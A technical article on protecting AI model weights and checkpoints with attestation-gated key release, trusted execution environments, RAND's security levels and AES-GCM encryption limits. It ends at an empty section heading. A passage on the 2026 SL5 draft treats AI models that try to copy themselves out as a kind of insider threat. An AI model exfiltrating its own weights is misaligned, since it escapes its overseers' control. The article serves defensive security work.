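# Policy-bound key management for encrypted model weights and checkpoints

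## Why weights are encrypted and what a policy-bound key is

In policy-bound key management, the owner of an AI model keeps its files encrypted, and a separate service holds the decryption keys. The service releases a key, or uses it on a requester's behalf, only when the request meets a written rule. For a trained model, the rule usually concerns software and machines more than people. A typical rule gives the key only to an approved program running on approved hardware, which excludes even the machines' administrators.

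### Weights, checkpoints and the cost of one copy

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. Running the model, called inference, means passing the user's input through layers of multiplications and additions with those numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one small drive.

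A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It holds a complete copy of the model's weights at that point, usually with the optimizer's state, which the training algorithm needs to continue. Training jobs save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. A thief who takes a late checkpoint can run the model and continue training it.

An attacker needs only one copy of a model's weights, because anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture (the order and layout of its operations) can run the model on rented machines. The developer's logging, usage limits and content filters do not apply there, and further training can remove the model's refusals. A company cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, and it may never learn of the theft because copying leaves the original untouched. The defender therefore has to protect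 every copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference, and they warn that insecure backups elsewhere may defeat the confidentiality it provides.

### Protecting the file instead of the network

Organisations traditionally used firewalls to keep outsiders off the network, but anyone who had logged in could reach a great deal inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) base text on zero trust, explains that this fails because an attacker who gets inside can move from machine to machine unhindered. It compares the arrangement to an airport, where staff screen passengers once at the checkpoint and then treat everyone in the boarding area as safe. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends making it as small as possible.

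Under zero trust, an organisation assumes that an attacker is already on its network, decides on each access request separately, and grants the least access the task needs. "Network location alone does not imply trust," Rose and colleagues (2020) write, so a request from the company's own data centre must meet the same requirements as one from outside. NIST's practice guide by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2025) still builds on the 2020 text.

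Data-centric zero trust applies this assumption to the files themselves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) describes a shift from a location-centric model to one centred on identity, context and data. The *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2025), by the Federal CDO Council and Federal CISO Council, which bring together US agencies' data and security chiefs, focuses on "securing the data itself, rather than the perimeter protecting it."

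Both texts address government data in general and neither deals with model weights, but CISA's model gives a useful scale for judging how demanding the idea is. It grades an agency's encryption in four stages:

- **Traditional:** the agency encrypts little and manages keys by hand.
- **Initial:** it encrypts everything in transit and, where feasible, data in storage, and begins to write formal key management policies.
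- **Advanced:** it encrypts both as far as possible, keeps keys out of program code and replaces them regularly.
- **Optimal:** it also encrypts data in use where appropriate, and enforces least privilege in key management across the whole organisation.

Policy-bound keys for weights belong at the last stage of zero trust adoption. Most organisations are probably some way from that stage, if US agencies are any guide. *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the zero trust plans of 17 of 22 agencies did not fully address federal guidance. The auditors examined plans, not encryption, so this is only indirect evidence.

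Under the data-centric approach, a copy of the weights is unreadable wherever it ends up, whether on a backup tape, a contractor's server or a thief's laptop, and a login on the internal network is not enough to read it. Every copy is encrypted, but the rule for reading it stays with the service that holds the key. The owner can therefore tighten the rule after a theft, and the stolen copy stays unreadable as long as no key has leaked. However, the owner now depends on the service. If it goes down, no server can load the model, and if it permanently loses the keys, the owner loses the model too.

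### Data keys, wrapping keys and the services that hold them

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble data and restore it. With AES, the standard algorithm, the key is 16 to 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the contents without it. With the weights encrypted, an operator can guard 32 bytes instead of two terabytes in many places. The key still has to be stored safely, because a key in a configuration file on the same cluster as the weights protects them against a stolen disk but little else.

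Large systems use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key can be stored beside the weights because it is useless without the wrapping key. The wrapping key normally stays inside the key management service (KMS), which holds keys and uses or releases them only as its policy allows. The KMS therefore handles only a few bytes per file, not the terabytes of weights.

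Many services keep their wrapping keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them without exporting them. An intruder who takes over the server in front of an HSM cannot extract the key, but may still be able to send the device requests to use it. The service therefore also needs a policy that specifies who may use the key.

### At rest, in transit and in use

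Data at rest is stored on a disk, a tape or a storage service. Data in transit is moving across a network. Data in use is in a machine's memory and processor while a program works on it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft on AI workloads in the cloud, starts from the usual practice of encrypting data at rest and in transit and decrypting it for processing.

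Weights protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted before a processor can compute with them. In simplified form, a neural network layer computes *y = Wx*, where *x* is a list of incoming numbers and *W* is a table of weights. Each output is a sum of products, *yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ*, so the processor needs the actual value of every *Wᵢⱼ*. Ordinary encryption deliberately destroys any numerical relation between a value and its encrypted form, so multiplying encrypted weights gives noise. Homomorphic encryption schemes preserve such relations and would in principle allow the computation, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The NIST draft of May 2026 does not rely on it either, and its demonstration decrypts the model before running it.

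At some point the weights are in a machine's memory as plaintext, meaning decrypted and readable. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read that memory. A person with cluster root, which means full administrator rights on the host machines of a training or inference cluster, can open any file, inspect any running program and load code into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Adding more software to the same machine does not solve this because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, if one piece of kernel code isolates a program, another can switch the isolation off.

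A trusted execution environment (TEE) moves the barrier into hardware. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host's administrator should be unable to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties:

- Even the kernel of the host's operating system cannot reach the TEE's memory.
- Debugging features such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside it, so an outsider cannot use them to watch or alter the program.
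- It can produce signed proof of the code that it is running.

The third property is attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software and configuration a machine has loaded. The statement identifies software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if even one byte of the code changes.

Vendors and standards bodies often call the result "encryption in use", which is slightly misleading. Data is encrypted in the memory chips, but the hardware decrypts it inside the TEE before the processor computes on it. The TEE protects this plaintext by limiting who can reach it. Bartock and colleagues repeatedly qualify this protection with the words "under normal operation", and they assume a patched machine whose configuration the owner has checked through attestation. Attestation relies on the hardware's signing key. If that key leaks, an attacker can forge attestations, so Pattern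 Labs and Anthropic say the cloud provider must guarantee its safekeeping.

### From knowing a key to meeting a policy

When an organisation simply encrypts its weights, anyone with the key can read them. An engineer might put the key in a settings file, a colleague might copy it into a script, and after a year nobody knows how many people have it. The key works for all of them, on any machine and at any time, even after they leave the company.

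With a policy-bound key, access depends on authorisation. The key management service checks each request against a release policy, a written set of conditions under which the key may be released or used. Bartock and colleagues give examples of policy requirements, including a specific approved version of the model software, up-to-date firmware in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and hardware that the owner has verified. No person needs to know the key, so an engineer who leaves the company has no key to take. Editing the policy changes who can read the weights without re-encrypting terabytes of data.

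Rose and colleagues describe every access as passing through a policy decision point, which grants or denies it, and a policy enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection. They advise placing both as close to the protected resource as possible. Key release does this by checking the policy immediately before decryption. The implicit trust zone shrinks from the whole cluster to the inside of one TEE.

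Key release fits the zero trust model only partly. Rose and colleagues want an organisation to keep re-evaluating trust during a session and to cut the connection if something changes. A key service can refuse the next request, but it cannot take back a data key it has already released, and a program can keep decrypting for as long as it holds the key. Releasing a key is therefore a more serious decision than opening a network connection, and the policy must be correct before the key is released.

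### One encrypted file, one request

Suppose an encrypted weights file is on a cluster's shared storage and an inference program has to load it. Anyone with cluster root can copy the file at any time but gets only scrambled data. The program obtains the key in the following sequence, which Bartock and colleagues demonstrate with Intel's products.

1. The program starts inside a TEE, in this case a virtual machine that Intel's TDX technology isolates from its host. It creates a temporary pair of keys: a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key, which alone can decrypt it and which stays with the program.
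2. The program obtains attestation evidence with the public key included in it and sends this to a verifier, the service that checks such evidence. The verifier returns a token containing the results.
3. The program sends the token to the key broker, together with a request for the data key. The broker is the service that takes the verifier's result, applies the release policy and passes the key on.
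4. The broker compares the values in the token with the reference values in its policy, which are the measurements that the owner has approved. A single mismatch ends the request. If all of them match, the broker turns to the KMS, which applies a separate policy of its own and, if that also allows the release, returns the data key.
5. The broker encrypts the data key so that only the program's private key can open the reply, and sends it back.
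6. The program recovers the data key inside the TEE, decrypts the file and loads the weights.

The public key in the second step protects the broker's reply from an administrator with root on the cluster. That administrator may control the network between these services and can read or alter every message. Someone who copies the reply cannot decrypt it, because the private key is inside the TEE. Substituting a different public key invalidates the hardware's signature on the evidence. The full protocol also needs protection against the replay of old evidence, which belongs with the detailed treatment of attestation.

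The weights and their key do exist in readable form in some places along the way:

| Place | What is there | What keeps cluster root from reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage, backups, network | Encrypted weights | Lack of the data key |
| KMS | Data key | The KMS's own access rules, provided that the cluster's administrators do not also run it |
| Key broker | Data key, between its arrival from the KMS and its re-encryption | The security of the machine on which the broker runs |
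| The program's TEE | Data key and plaintext weights | Hardware isolation |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) | Plaintext weights | Hardware isolation, if the GPU supports it and the operator has switched it on |

In Bartock and colleagues' sequence, the broker receives the data key from the KMS and then encrypts it for the program, so whoever controls the broker can take the key without compromising a TEE. Their demonstration stores the broker's administrator name and password in an unencrypted settings file for the inference program. They describe this as a convenience for the demonstration and not as good practice, but an installation that kept the shortcut would let anyone who can read the file log in to the broker.

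### Against whom it holds

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a post about a similar key-release sequence for GPU clusters, treats the host's operating system and root administrator as untrusted and promises that the model is never exposed to the host in plaintext. According to the post, the architecture does not repair vulnerabilities in the approved program, secure network connections between applications, or prevent an operator from shutting the workload down. The first exclusion matters most for weights. Attestation shows that the approved program is running, but if that program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the service will still release the key to it.

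Other people can get the weights without attacking the hardware. An engineer who can edit the release policy can add their own program to the approved list. A developer who can slip a few lines into the next approved version can make it write the decrypted weights to disk, and its measurement will match because the owner approved it. Models with dangerous capabilities need the upper levels of protection on the research organisation RAND's scale. For these models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of training.

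This design offers different levels of protection against a thief with a backup tape, a cloud provider's technician, an administrator with cluster root and the person who approves the software, and it offers hardly any against some of them. An assessment of a particular system therefore needs to identify whom it protects against.

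## Listing every copy of the weights and choosing the attacker to stop

A release policy protects a copy of the weights only if that copy is encrypted under a key the policy controls. Building the system therefore starts with an inventory of every place the weights exist, who can read them there, and whether they ever exist in plaintext. The owner can use this list to decide which attackers the design must stop, and therefore how strictly it must handle keys.

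### Where the copies come from

Training a large model routinely produces many copies of its weights. Engineers keep several checkpoints from each run in case the latest one is damaged. Other teams derive new versions from the finished model, and storage systems duplicate all of these files. The table describes a typical cluster with no restrictions yet in place.

| Copy | Who can usually read it | Where it lies in plaintext |
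|---|---|---|
| Periodic checkpoints | Training team, storage administrators, anyone with cluster root | Shared storage, unless the job encrypts before writing |
| Optimizer state | The same people | The same storage, sometimes with a second copy of the weights inside |
| Fine-tuned versions | The researchers or product team that made them | Shared storage and the machines that did the fine-tuning |
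| Quantized versions | Inference engineers, and any partner who runs the model on its own machines | The machine that converted the model and every server that loads it |
| Evaluation copies | Testers and researchers | Personal working directories |
| Local caches | Anyone with root on that server | The server's own disk, if the program caches the file after decrypting it |
| Replicas | Administrators at each site | Wherever the original did, plus the memory of each server that runs the model |
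| Backups | Backup operators and whoever holds the tape or disk | The backup itself, if the original was in plaintext that day |

Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training calls for) and one of the gradient's square. At four bytes each, these averages take up eight terabytes for a trillion weights, and a thief cannot run the model with them alone. However, many training jobs compute with 16-bit numbers and keep a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates, and some training software saves that copy in the optimizer's files. An owner who encrypts the files labelled "model" but not those labelled "optimizer" may leave the most exact copy of the weights in plaintext.

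Quantized versions store each weight in fewer bits, so a trillion weights take up half a terabyte at 4 bits instead of two terabytes at 16 bits. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, notes that 4-bit versions perform decently, so defenders should judge the size of a theft by the smaller figure. It also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its many sub-networks for each input. The inventory should therefore include quantized and partial copies.

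Operating systems and storage services also make copies automatically. When a program crashes, the system may write its memory to a file for debugging, and that file can contain the decrypted weights. A server that runs short of memory may move some of its contents to disk. Many storage services can keep old versions of a file, so an engineer who overwrites a plaintext checkpoint with an encrypted one may leave the plaintext version in storage.

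An owner can leave models it has already published off the list because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies of them has no value. A private fine-tuned version of a public model still belongs on the list.

### Making the list and keeping it true

The following procedure works from the programs that write weights, because a search of the storage alone misses copies that appear only briefly.

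1. List every job that writes weights, including conversion, evaluation and backup jobs, and record every destination, temporary directories included.
2. Search all storage for copies that no listed job explains. Plaintext weights are fairly easy to find because the files are very large and the common formats have recognisable headers. For encrypted copies, compare the files with the KMS's log of data keys.
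3. For each copy, record an owner, a deletion date, the people who can read the file, the people who can obtain its key, and any point at which plaintext reaches a disk.
4. Delete what nobody needs and encrypt the rest, then check that old versions and backups have gone too.
5. Remove the permissions that allowed the unexplained copies, and repeat the search regularly.

The inventory needs separate entries for file access and key access because they often differ widely. If 200 people can read a storage system and five can obtain the data key, a plaintext checkpoint there has 200 possible readers, while an encrypted one has at most five.

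RAND's benchmarks require control over copies from SL2 upwards. At SL2 an organisation either uses technical controls to prevent unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3 it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a shorter guide, advises storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. RAND's full list of controls for the deployment phase adds secure backups and a central inventory, but the inventory is required only for production models. Taken literally, that would leave out most of the table above, including every intermediate checkpoint.

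### Why one forgotten copy is enough

A thief who finds a plaintext copy of the weights does not need a key. The KMS receives no request, so it cannot refuse or log one, however strict its policy is. Encrypting nineteen of twenty copies therefore gives little protection against a patient attacker, who can look for the unencrypted one.

RAND lists additional, less secure copies of the weights among 38 methods of attack and describes two ways they arise. Someone may deliberately make a copy, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, that the security team doesn't know about or doesn't protect properly. Or people may forget to delete a temporary copy, such as a checkpoint left over from training.

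RAND's examples of this method involve data other than model weights, but the mechanism is the same. Thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers took Uber user data from database backups in a less secure environment. An unencrypted USB device that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street held details of security patrols and camera locations.

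The number of copies matters even if each is fairly safe. If every copy had an independent one per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* copies leaked would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18 per cent for 20 copies. This figure is only an illustration, because real copies share administrators and storage systems, so their risks are not independent. Deleting unused copies still improves security, and it takes little effort and no cryptography.

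### What encryption at rest stops

If the inventory is complete and every stored copy is encrypted, the encryption protects the weights from people who obtain only the stored bytes.

| Attack | Does encryption at rest alone stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals a disk or finds a discarded one | Yes, provided that the key is not on the disk |
| A mistake makes a storage bucket (a container in a cloud storage service) public | Yes, if the owner encrypted the files before uploading them or if decryption needs a separate permission. No, if the storage service decrypts for everyone who can read the bucket |
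| Someone misuses an account that may use the key | No. The KMS treats the request as legitimate |
| An administrator reads the memory of a server that is running the model | No. The weights are there in plaintext |

The condition in the second row is easy to overlook because cloud storage services commonly encrypt files on their own disks and decrypt them automatically for any permitted user. This protects against theft of the provider's disks, but if the owner makes the bucket public by mistake, everyone becomes a permitted user. RAND recounts that Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an access token that gave permission to more files than its creators intended. A storage service that decrypts files automatically would do so for anyone holding such a token, so the owner needs a key whose permissions are separate from those on the files.

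Some accounts with permission to use the key are easy to forget. Experts told RAND that certain employees, for instance in legal or operations departments, may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. This particularly concerns RAND because it bypasses many other defences. The inventory should list these employees as readers of every copy their keys can decrypt.

Memory can also leak to people who are not administrators. LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability researchers revealed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory, which file encryption does not protect. RAND notes that this data might include model weights.

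### RAND's five levels

Encrypted storage with well-kept keys is enough for an owner worried about lost disks, but not for one worried about its own administrators. RAND's scale orders such choices by class of attacker. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate which of the 38 attack methods were feasible for each class. It then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks. Each level also includes the defences from all lower levels.

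| Level | Attackers | Encryption and keys | TEE | Approval by several people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted mass attacks | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks | None listed | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | At least 256-bit encryption, all keys in a KMS | None listed | None listed |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Weights and keys on machines that do nothing less sensitive | None listed | Several people, one of them a senior executive, approve each full copy; at least two approve changes to sensitive code |
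| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A key that is generated inside the TEE and never stored elsewhere | Required where available, running only audited and signed code | As at SL3, with a delay of, say, 24 hours before changes to the code that handles weights take effect |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No means of recovering a lost key | Weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside a device like an HSM | Several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network; nobody works on the system alone |

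Many organisations will recognise their own arrangements in SL2, with strong encryption and keys in a KMS. RAND excludes insiders from the threats at that level but calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. The KMS releases the key to any account with the right permission, including a dishonest engineer's.

At SL3, RAND deals with insiders mainly by restricting what people can do with the weights. Even authorised users get no direct read access and work through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests three kinds:

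- a reviewed service that accepts text and returns only the model's output
- a server that runs researchers' own code but limits how much data comes out, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour
- a room with an isolated network, where researchers can do what they like but cannot bring in or take out storage devices.

These interfaces can replace the evaluation copies in the inventory, although RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability tools need full access to the weights and so do not fit any of them. An output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour lets a server release about 3.5 gigabytes a year, less than one per cent of a half-terabyte quantized copy. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers colluded, or one attacker controlled all 50 accounts, they could extract 600 gigabytes in a year, more than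 the whole quantized copy. The limit on total output therefore matters more than the personal quota.

The SL3 controls don't hide the weights from someone with root on the machines that hold them, because the SL3 benchmark doesn't include a TEE. RAND would limit that risk by letting at most 20 people copy the weights and by monitoring what they do. At SL4, RAND adds a technical barrier by requiring that the approved code inside the TEE be unable to output the weights or their key.

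RAND's wording on the SL4 key is stricter than Bartock and colleagues' sequence, in which the data key comes from a KMS outside the TEE. Taken literally, it would rule out a central key service, which would be awkward for a model that runs on hundreds of servers that all need to decrypt the same file. A designer could come close to meeting it by running the KMS and the key broker in their own TEEs, so that the key never leaves protected hardware unencrypted. Anyone who claims SL4 for a policy-bound system should explain how it meets this requirement. They would also need to meet SL4's other requirements, including hardware limits on outgoing data and four independent layers of defence.

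RAND presents the scale's benchmarks as informed estimates, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that TEEs were the next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology for graphics processors not ready for production. RAND leaves others to decide which models need which level.

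### The SL5 draft of 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach that level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. The SL5 Task Force's web copy (2026), marked as updated on 4 June, is still numbered version 0.1.

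Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They expect such an attacker to be most interested in a company close to automating AI research. They also treat AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, though the draft has no measures specific to them yet.

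Their main answer is the weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connection. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, inference and interpretability research, happens inside an enclave. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody can write and run code interactively, so a researcher has no convenient way to leave an evaluation copy in a working directory. The inventory then has to cover only a few enclaves instead of the whole company.

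Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, so that even an undetected thief would need an impractically long time to take the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output users legitimately need, and they leave the exact figure open. RAND's example at SL4 is five per cent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about three kilobytes a second for the whole site, which is perhaps 800 tokens (word fragments) a second. This might be enough for internal research but hardly for a popular public service.

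The limit also changes how replicas and backups move. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave, so a full checkpoint has to travel between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues call for "appropriate physical safeguards" during transport but do not specify how the receiving site gets the key.

Under the proposal, each AI accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip) would have its own secure storage that the host machine cannot reach, and an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Data would arrive encrypted, be decrypted only inside the accelerator, and be encrypted again before the host could access it. This would protect the weights better than decrypting the file in a virtual machine's TEE, because the main processor would never hold them in plaintext, but accelerators on sale today do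 not fully support it. Two people would also have to approve any operation on the weights or their keys (dual authorization).

The draft has much less on files at rest. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Except for a few specific uses, they leave the choice of cryptography to existing government frameworks and each organisation's own policy. RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 give more direct instructions for an engineer who has to encrypt checkpoints this year, but even those specify little beyond the strength of the encryption and where the key is kept.

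## Encrypting weights and checkpoints

RAND's middle security levels call for 256-bit encryption with the keys in a KMS, but an engineer still has to apply this to files of several terabytes. The standard algorithm, AES-GCM, has limits on how much one key can safely encrypt. A training job that saves its state in small pieces can exceed one of these limits during its second checkpoint. The engineer also needs a way to detect altered or replaced files.

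### What AES-GCM does to a file

NIST Special Publication 800-38D, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), specifies AES-GCM. The 2007 edition still applies. NIST is inviting comments on a revision in its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which contains no draft text.

AES-GCM encrypts a file and also lets the reader check it for tampering. It numbers the file's 16-byte blocks and runs AES on each number together with a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. It then combines the output with the block by XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the AES output has a 1:

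*Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, nonce, i)*

Here *K* is the data key, *Pᵢ* a block of plaintext and *Cᵢ* its encrypted form. Applying the same operation to *Cᵢ* restores the plaintext. No block depends on another, so hardware can process many at once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security hardware for AI chips, notes that a chip can compute the AES output before the data arrives.

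To detect tampering, AES-GCM computes an authentication tag, normally 16 bytes long. It treats the encrypted data as blocks *X₁* to *Xₘ* and computes *X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H*, where *H* is a secret value derived from the key and the dot is a multiplication defined for 128-bit blocks. It then encrypts the result. The tag can also cover associated data, which stays readable but can't be changed without detection. The reader recomputes the tag, and if it differs from the stored one, decryption returns an error instead of the plaintext.

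These protections fail if a nonce repeats under the same key. Two files encrypted this way are XORed with the same AES output, which cancels when an attacker XORs the ciphertexts: *C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′*. Suppose an owner encrypts two versions of a model with the same key and nonces and publishes the weights of the earlier one. Anyone with both encrypted files can then compute the private weights as *P′ = C ⊕ C′ ⊕ P*, without the key. A repeated nonce can also reveal *H*, which lets an attacker forge tags. NIST calls unique nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key".

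### Encrypting a checkpoint step by step

In this procedure, the program that writes the checkpoint also encrypts it, so plaintext need not reach shared storage at all.

1. Ask the KMS for a new data key. The KMS returns it twice, once in plaintext and once wrapped. Keep the plaintext key in memory only.
2. Split each file into chunks of a fixed size, for example 64 MiB.
3. Give each chunk a nonce that will not occur again under this data key. The chunk's number will do, provided that it is unique across all the files that share the key.
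4. Assemble the associated data: the model's name, its version or training step, the file's name, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks.
5. Encrypt the chunk with AES-256-GCM and write out the result with its tag.
6. Write a header with the wrapped data key, the wrapping key's identifier and the chunk size, and sign it.
7. Read the encrypted file back, decrypt it in memory and compare it with the original.
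8. Erase the data key from memory and delete any plaintext copy, including temporary files and old versions that the storage system has kept.

If the file stores each chunk's nonce beside it and the associated data omits the chunk's position, someone with write access to storage but no key could swap two chunks along with their nonces and tags. Both chunks would pass authentication, and the model would load with weights in the wrong places. Including the position in the associated data makes both checks fail, and including the total number of chunks makes it possible to detect a truncated file.

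The loader must build the associated data from its own request instead of copying it from the file's header. If an operator requests version 7 but gets a version 5 file, the check will fail when the loader uses the requested version and pass when it uses the version in the header.

Chunk numbers are safe as nonces only if the program encrypts each position once per data key. If a job crashes halfway through a checkpoint and writes it again, or an administrator restores its virtual machine from a snapshot, the program may reuse the same numbers to encrypt different weights. If an encryption module cannot recover its place in the nonce sequence after a power failure, NIST requires it to stop until it has a fresh key. Using a new data key for every attempt and never editing an encrypted file in place covers all these cases.

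Large training jobs write a checkpoint from many machines at once. For this case, NIST describes a two-part nonce and suggests 32 bits to identify the device and 64 bits for a counter. A thousand machines can then share one data key without coordinating, as long as each has a unique identifier.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that works in much this way. The format extends Safetensors, a widely used format for weights, whose header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers such as one layer's weights). Every tensor has its own random data key, and a master key (the paper's term for the wrapping key) wraps them all. The signed header holds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags. Encryption doesn't change a tensor's length, so a program can still find and decrypt just the tensors it needs. The additions took up only 178 kilobytes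 for a model with 32 billion weights.

The header stays readable so that existing software can use it, but its names and shapes disclose much of the model's architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the things a model owner may want to keep confidential. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), a post about work still in development, instead describes encrypting the whole model as a container image, the standard package for cloud software. The contents are then unreadable until they reach a TEE, but Zhu and colleagues warn that encrypting a whole model file, header included, rules out loading it piece by piece.

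Zhu and colleagues also offer partial encryption. Encrypting a tenth of the tensors in an 8-billion-weight model slowed saving by only about 5 per cent, and they suggest that owners could encrypt just the proprietary parts. But they picked the tensors at random and measured only time and memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thief could rebuild a useful model from the other nine tenths. Partial encryption makes most sense for a fine-tuned version of a public model, where the unencrypted tensors are already public.

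### Encryption by the storage service or by the client

With server-side encryption, the storage service encrypts files automatically. With client-side encryption, the program encrypts the file before uploading it, and the service never holds the key.

| | Server-side | Client-side |
|---|---|---|
| What the storage service handles | Plaintext and, at least briefly, the data key | Encrypted data only |
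| What an authorised account receives | Plaintext | Encrypted data; the account must obtain the key separately |
| Who asks the KMS for the key | Usually the storage service, on the account's behalf | The program that will use the weights |
| Whether the release policy can demand attestation of that program | Usually not | Yes |
| Main burden on the owner | Setting permissions | Running the encryption software and not losing the keys |

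Giving the server-side key its own permissions protects the contents of a bucket that someone makes public by mistake. However, the storage service still delivers plaintext to every account with permission for both the file and the key, and the KMS receives no information about the program that reads the file. A release policy that depends on attestation therefore needs client-side encryption. Bartock and colleagues likewise describe encrypting the model under a key that only the organisation deploying it can access. An owner can use both methods, with server-side encryption protecting any files that someone forgot to encrypt before upload.

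### How much one key can encrypt

For a model with a trillion weights, a full training checkpoint that stores a four-byte weight and two four-byte optimizer values per weight takes 12 TB, compared with 2 TB for the weights file. NIST limits a single AES-GCM message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB, so the weights file needs at least 30 chunks and the checkpoint at least 175. In practice the chunks should be much smaller, because a program should not use any part of a chunk until it has checked the tag, and therefore has to hold the whole chunk in memory.

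NIST also limits each key to 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, if the nonces are random 96-bit values. With *n* random nonces, the chance that any two coincide is about *n²*/2⁹⁷, which is 2⁻³³ at the limit and so within the 2⁻³² that NIST allows. Chunk size determines how soon a key reaches the limit.

| Chunk size | Chunks per 12 TB checkpoint | Checkpoints per key | Size of the tags per checkpoint |
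|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 2.9 billion | 1.5 | 47 GB |
| 1 MiB | 11.4 million | 375 | 183 MB |
| 64 MiB | 179,000 | 24,000 | 2.9 MB |

With 4 KiB chunks, a training job would exhaust its key halfway through the second checkpoint. Engineers in other fields also run into the message limit, which participants at two public workshops called a significant problem, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). For the revision, NIST has proposed a wider variant of AES-GCM with 192-bit nonces, which could allow 2⁶⁴ messages per key.

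The figure of 24,000 checkpoints is too high because the total amount of data encrypted also matters. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2025), a draft from an internet standards research group, bounds the risk. If one key encrypts *s* blocks in *q* messages, an attacker's advantage in telling the result from random noise is at most (*s* + *q* + 1)²/2¹²⁹. Keeping this below 2⁻³² limits each key to about 6.4 PB, or some 530 checkpoints. At 2⁻⁵⁰, the target in the draft's examples, the limit is 12.4 TB, or one checkpoint.

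Exceeding the data limit does not by itself expose the weights, because the formula bounds a small statistical advantage that grows gradually. A single repeated nonce, however, can expose plaintext immediately. The data limit is still a good reason to change keys often. The message limit does not apply if every nonce is a 96-bit value built from a device number and a counter.

AWS's client-side encryption library avoids both limits by deriving a fresh key for each file. It feeds the data key and a random 256-bit value into a hash-based function, then uses the derived key to encrypt the file in 4 KB pieces, with each piece's number as the nonce. At this piece size, one derived key can encrypt at most 2⁴⁴ bytes (17.6 TB), enough for the 12 TB checkpoint. Günther's formula gives a risk of about 2⁻⁴⁹ for a checkpoint that size. AWS warns that the library's legacy version and unusual settings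 may offer weaker guarantees, so the configuration is worth checking.

### What encryption costs in time

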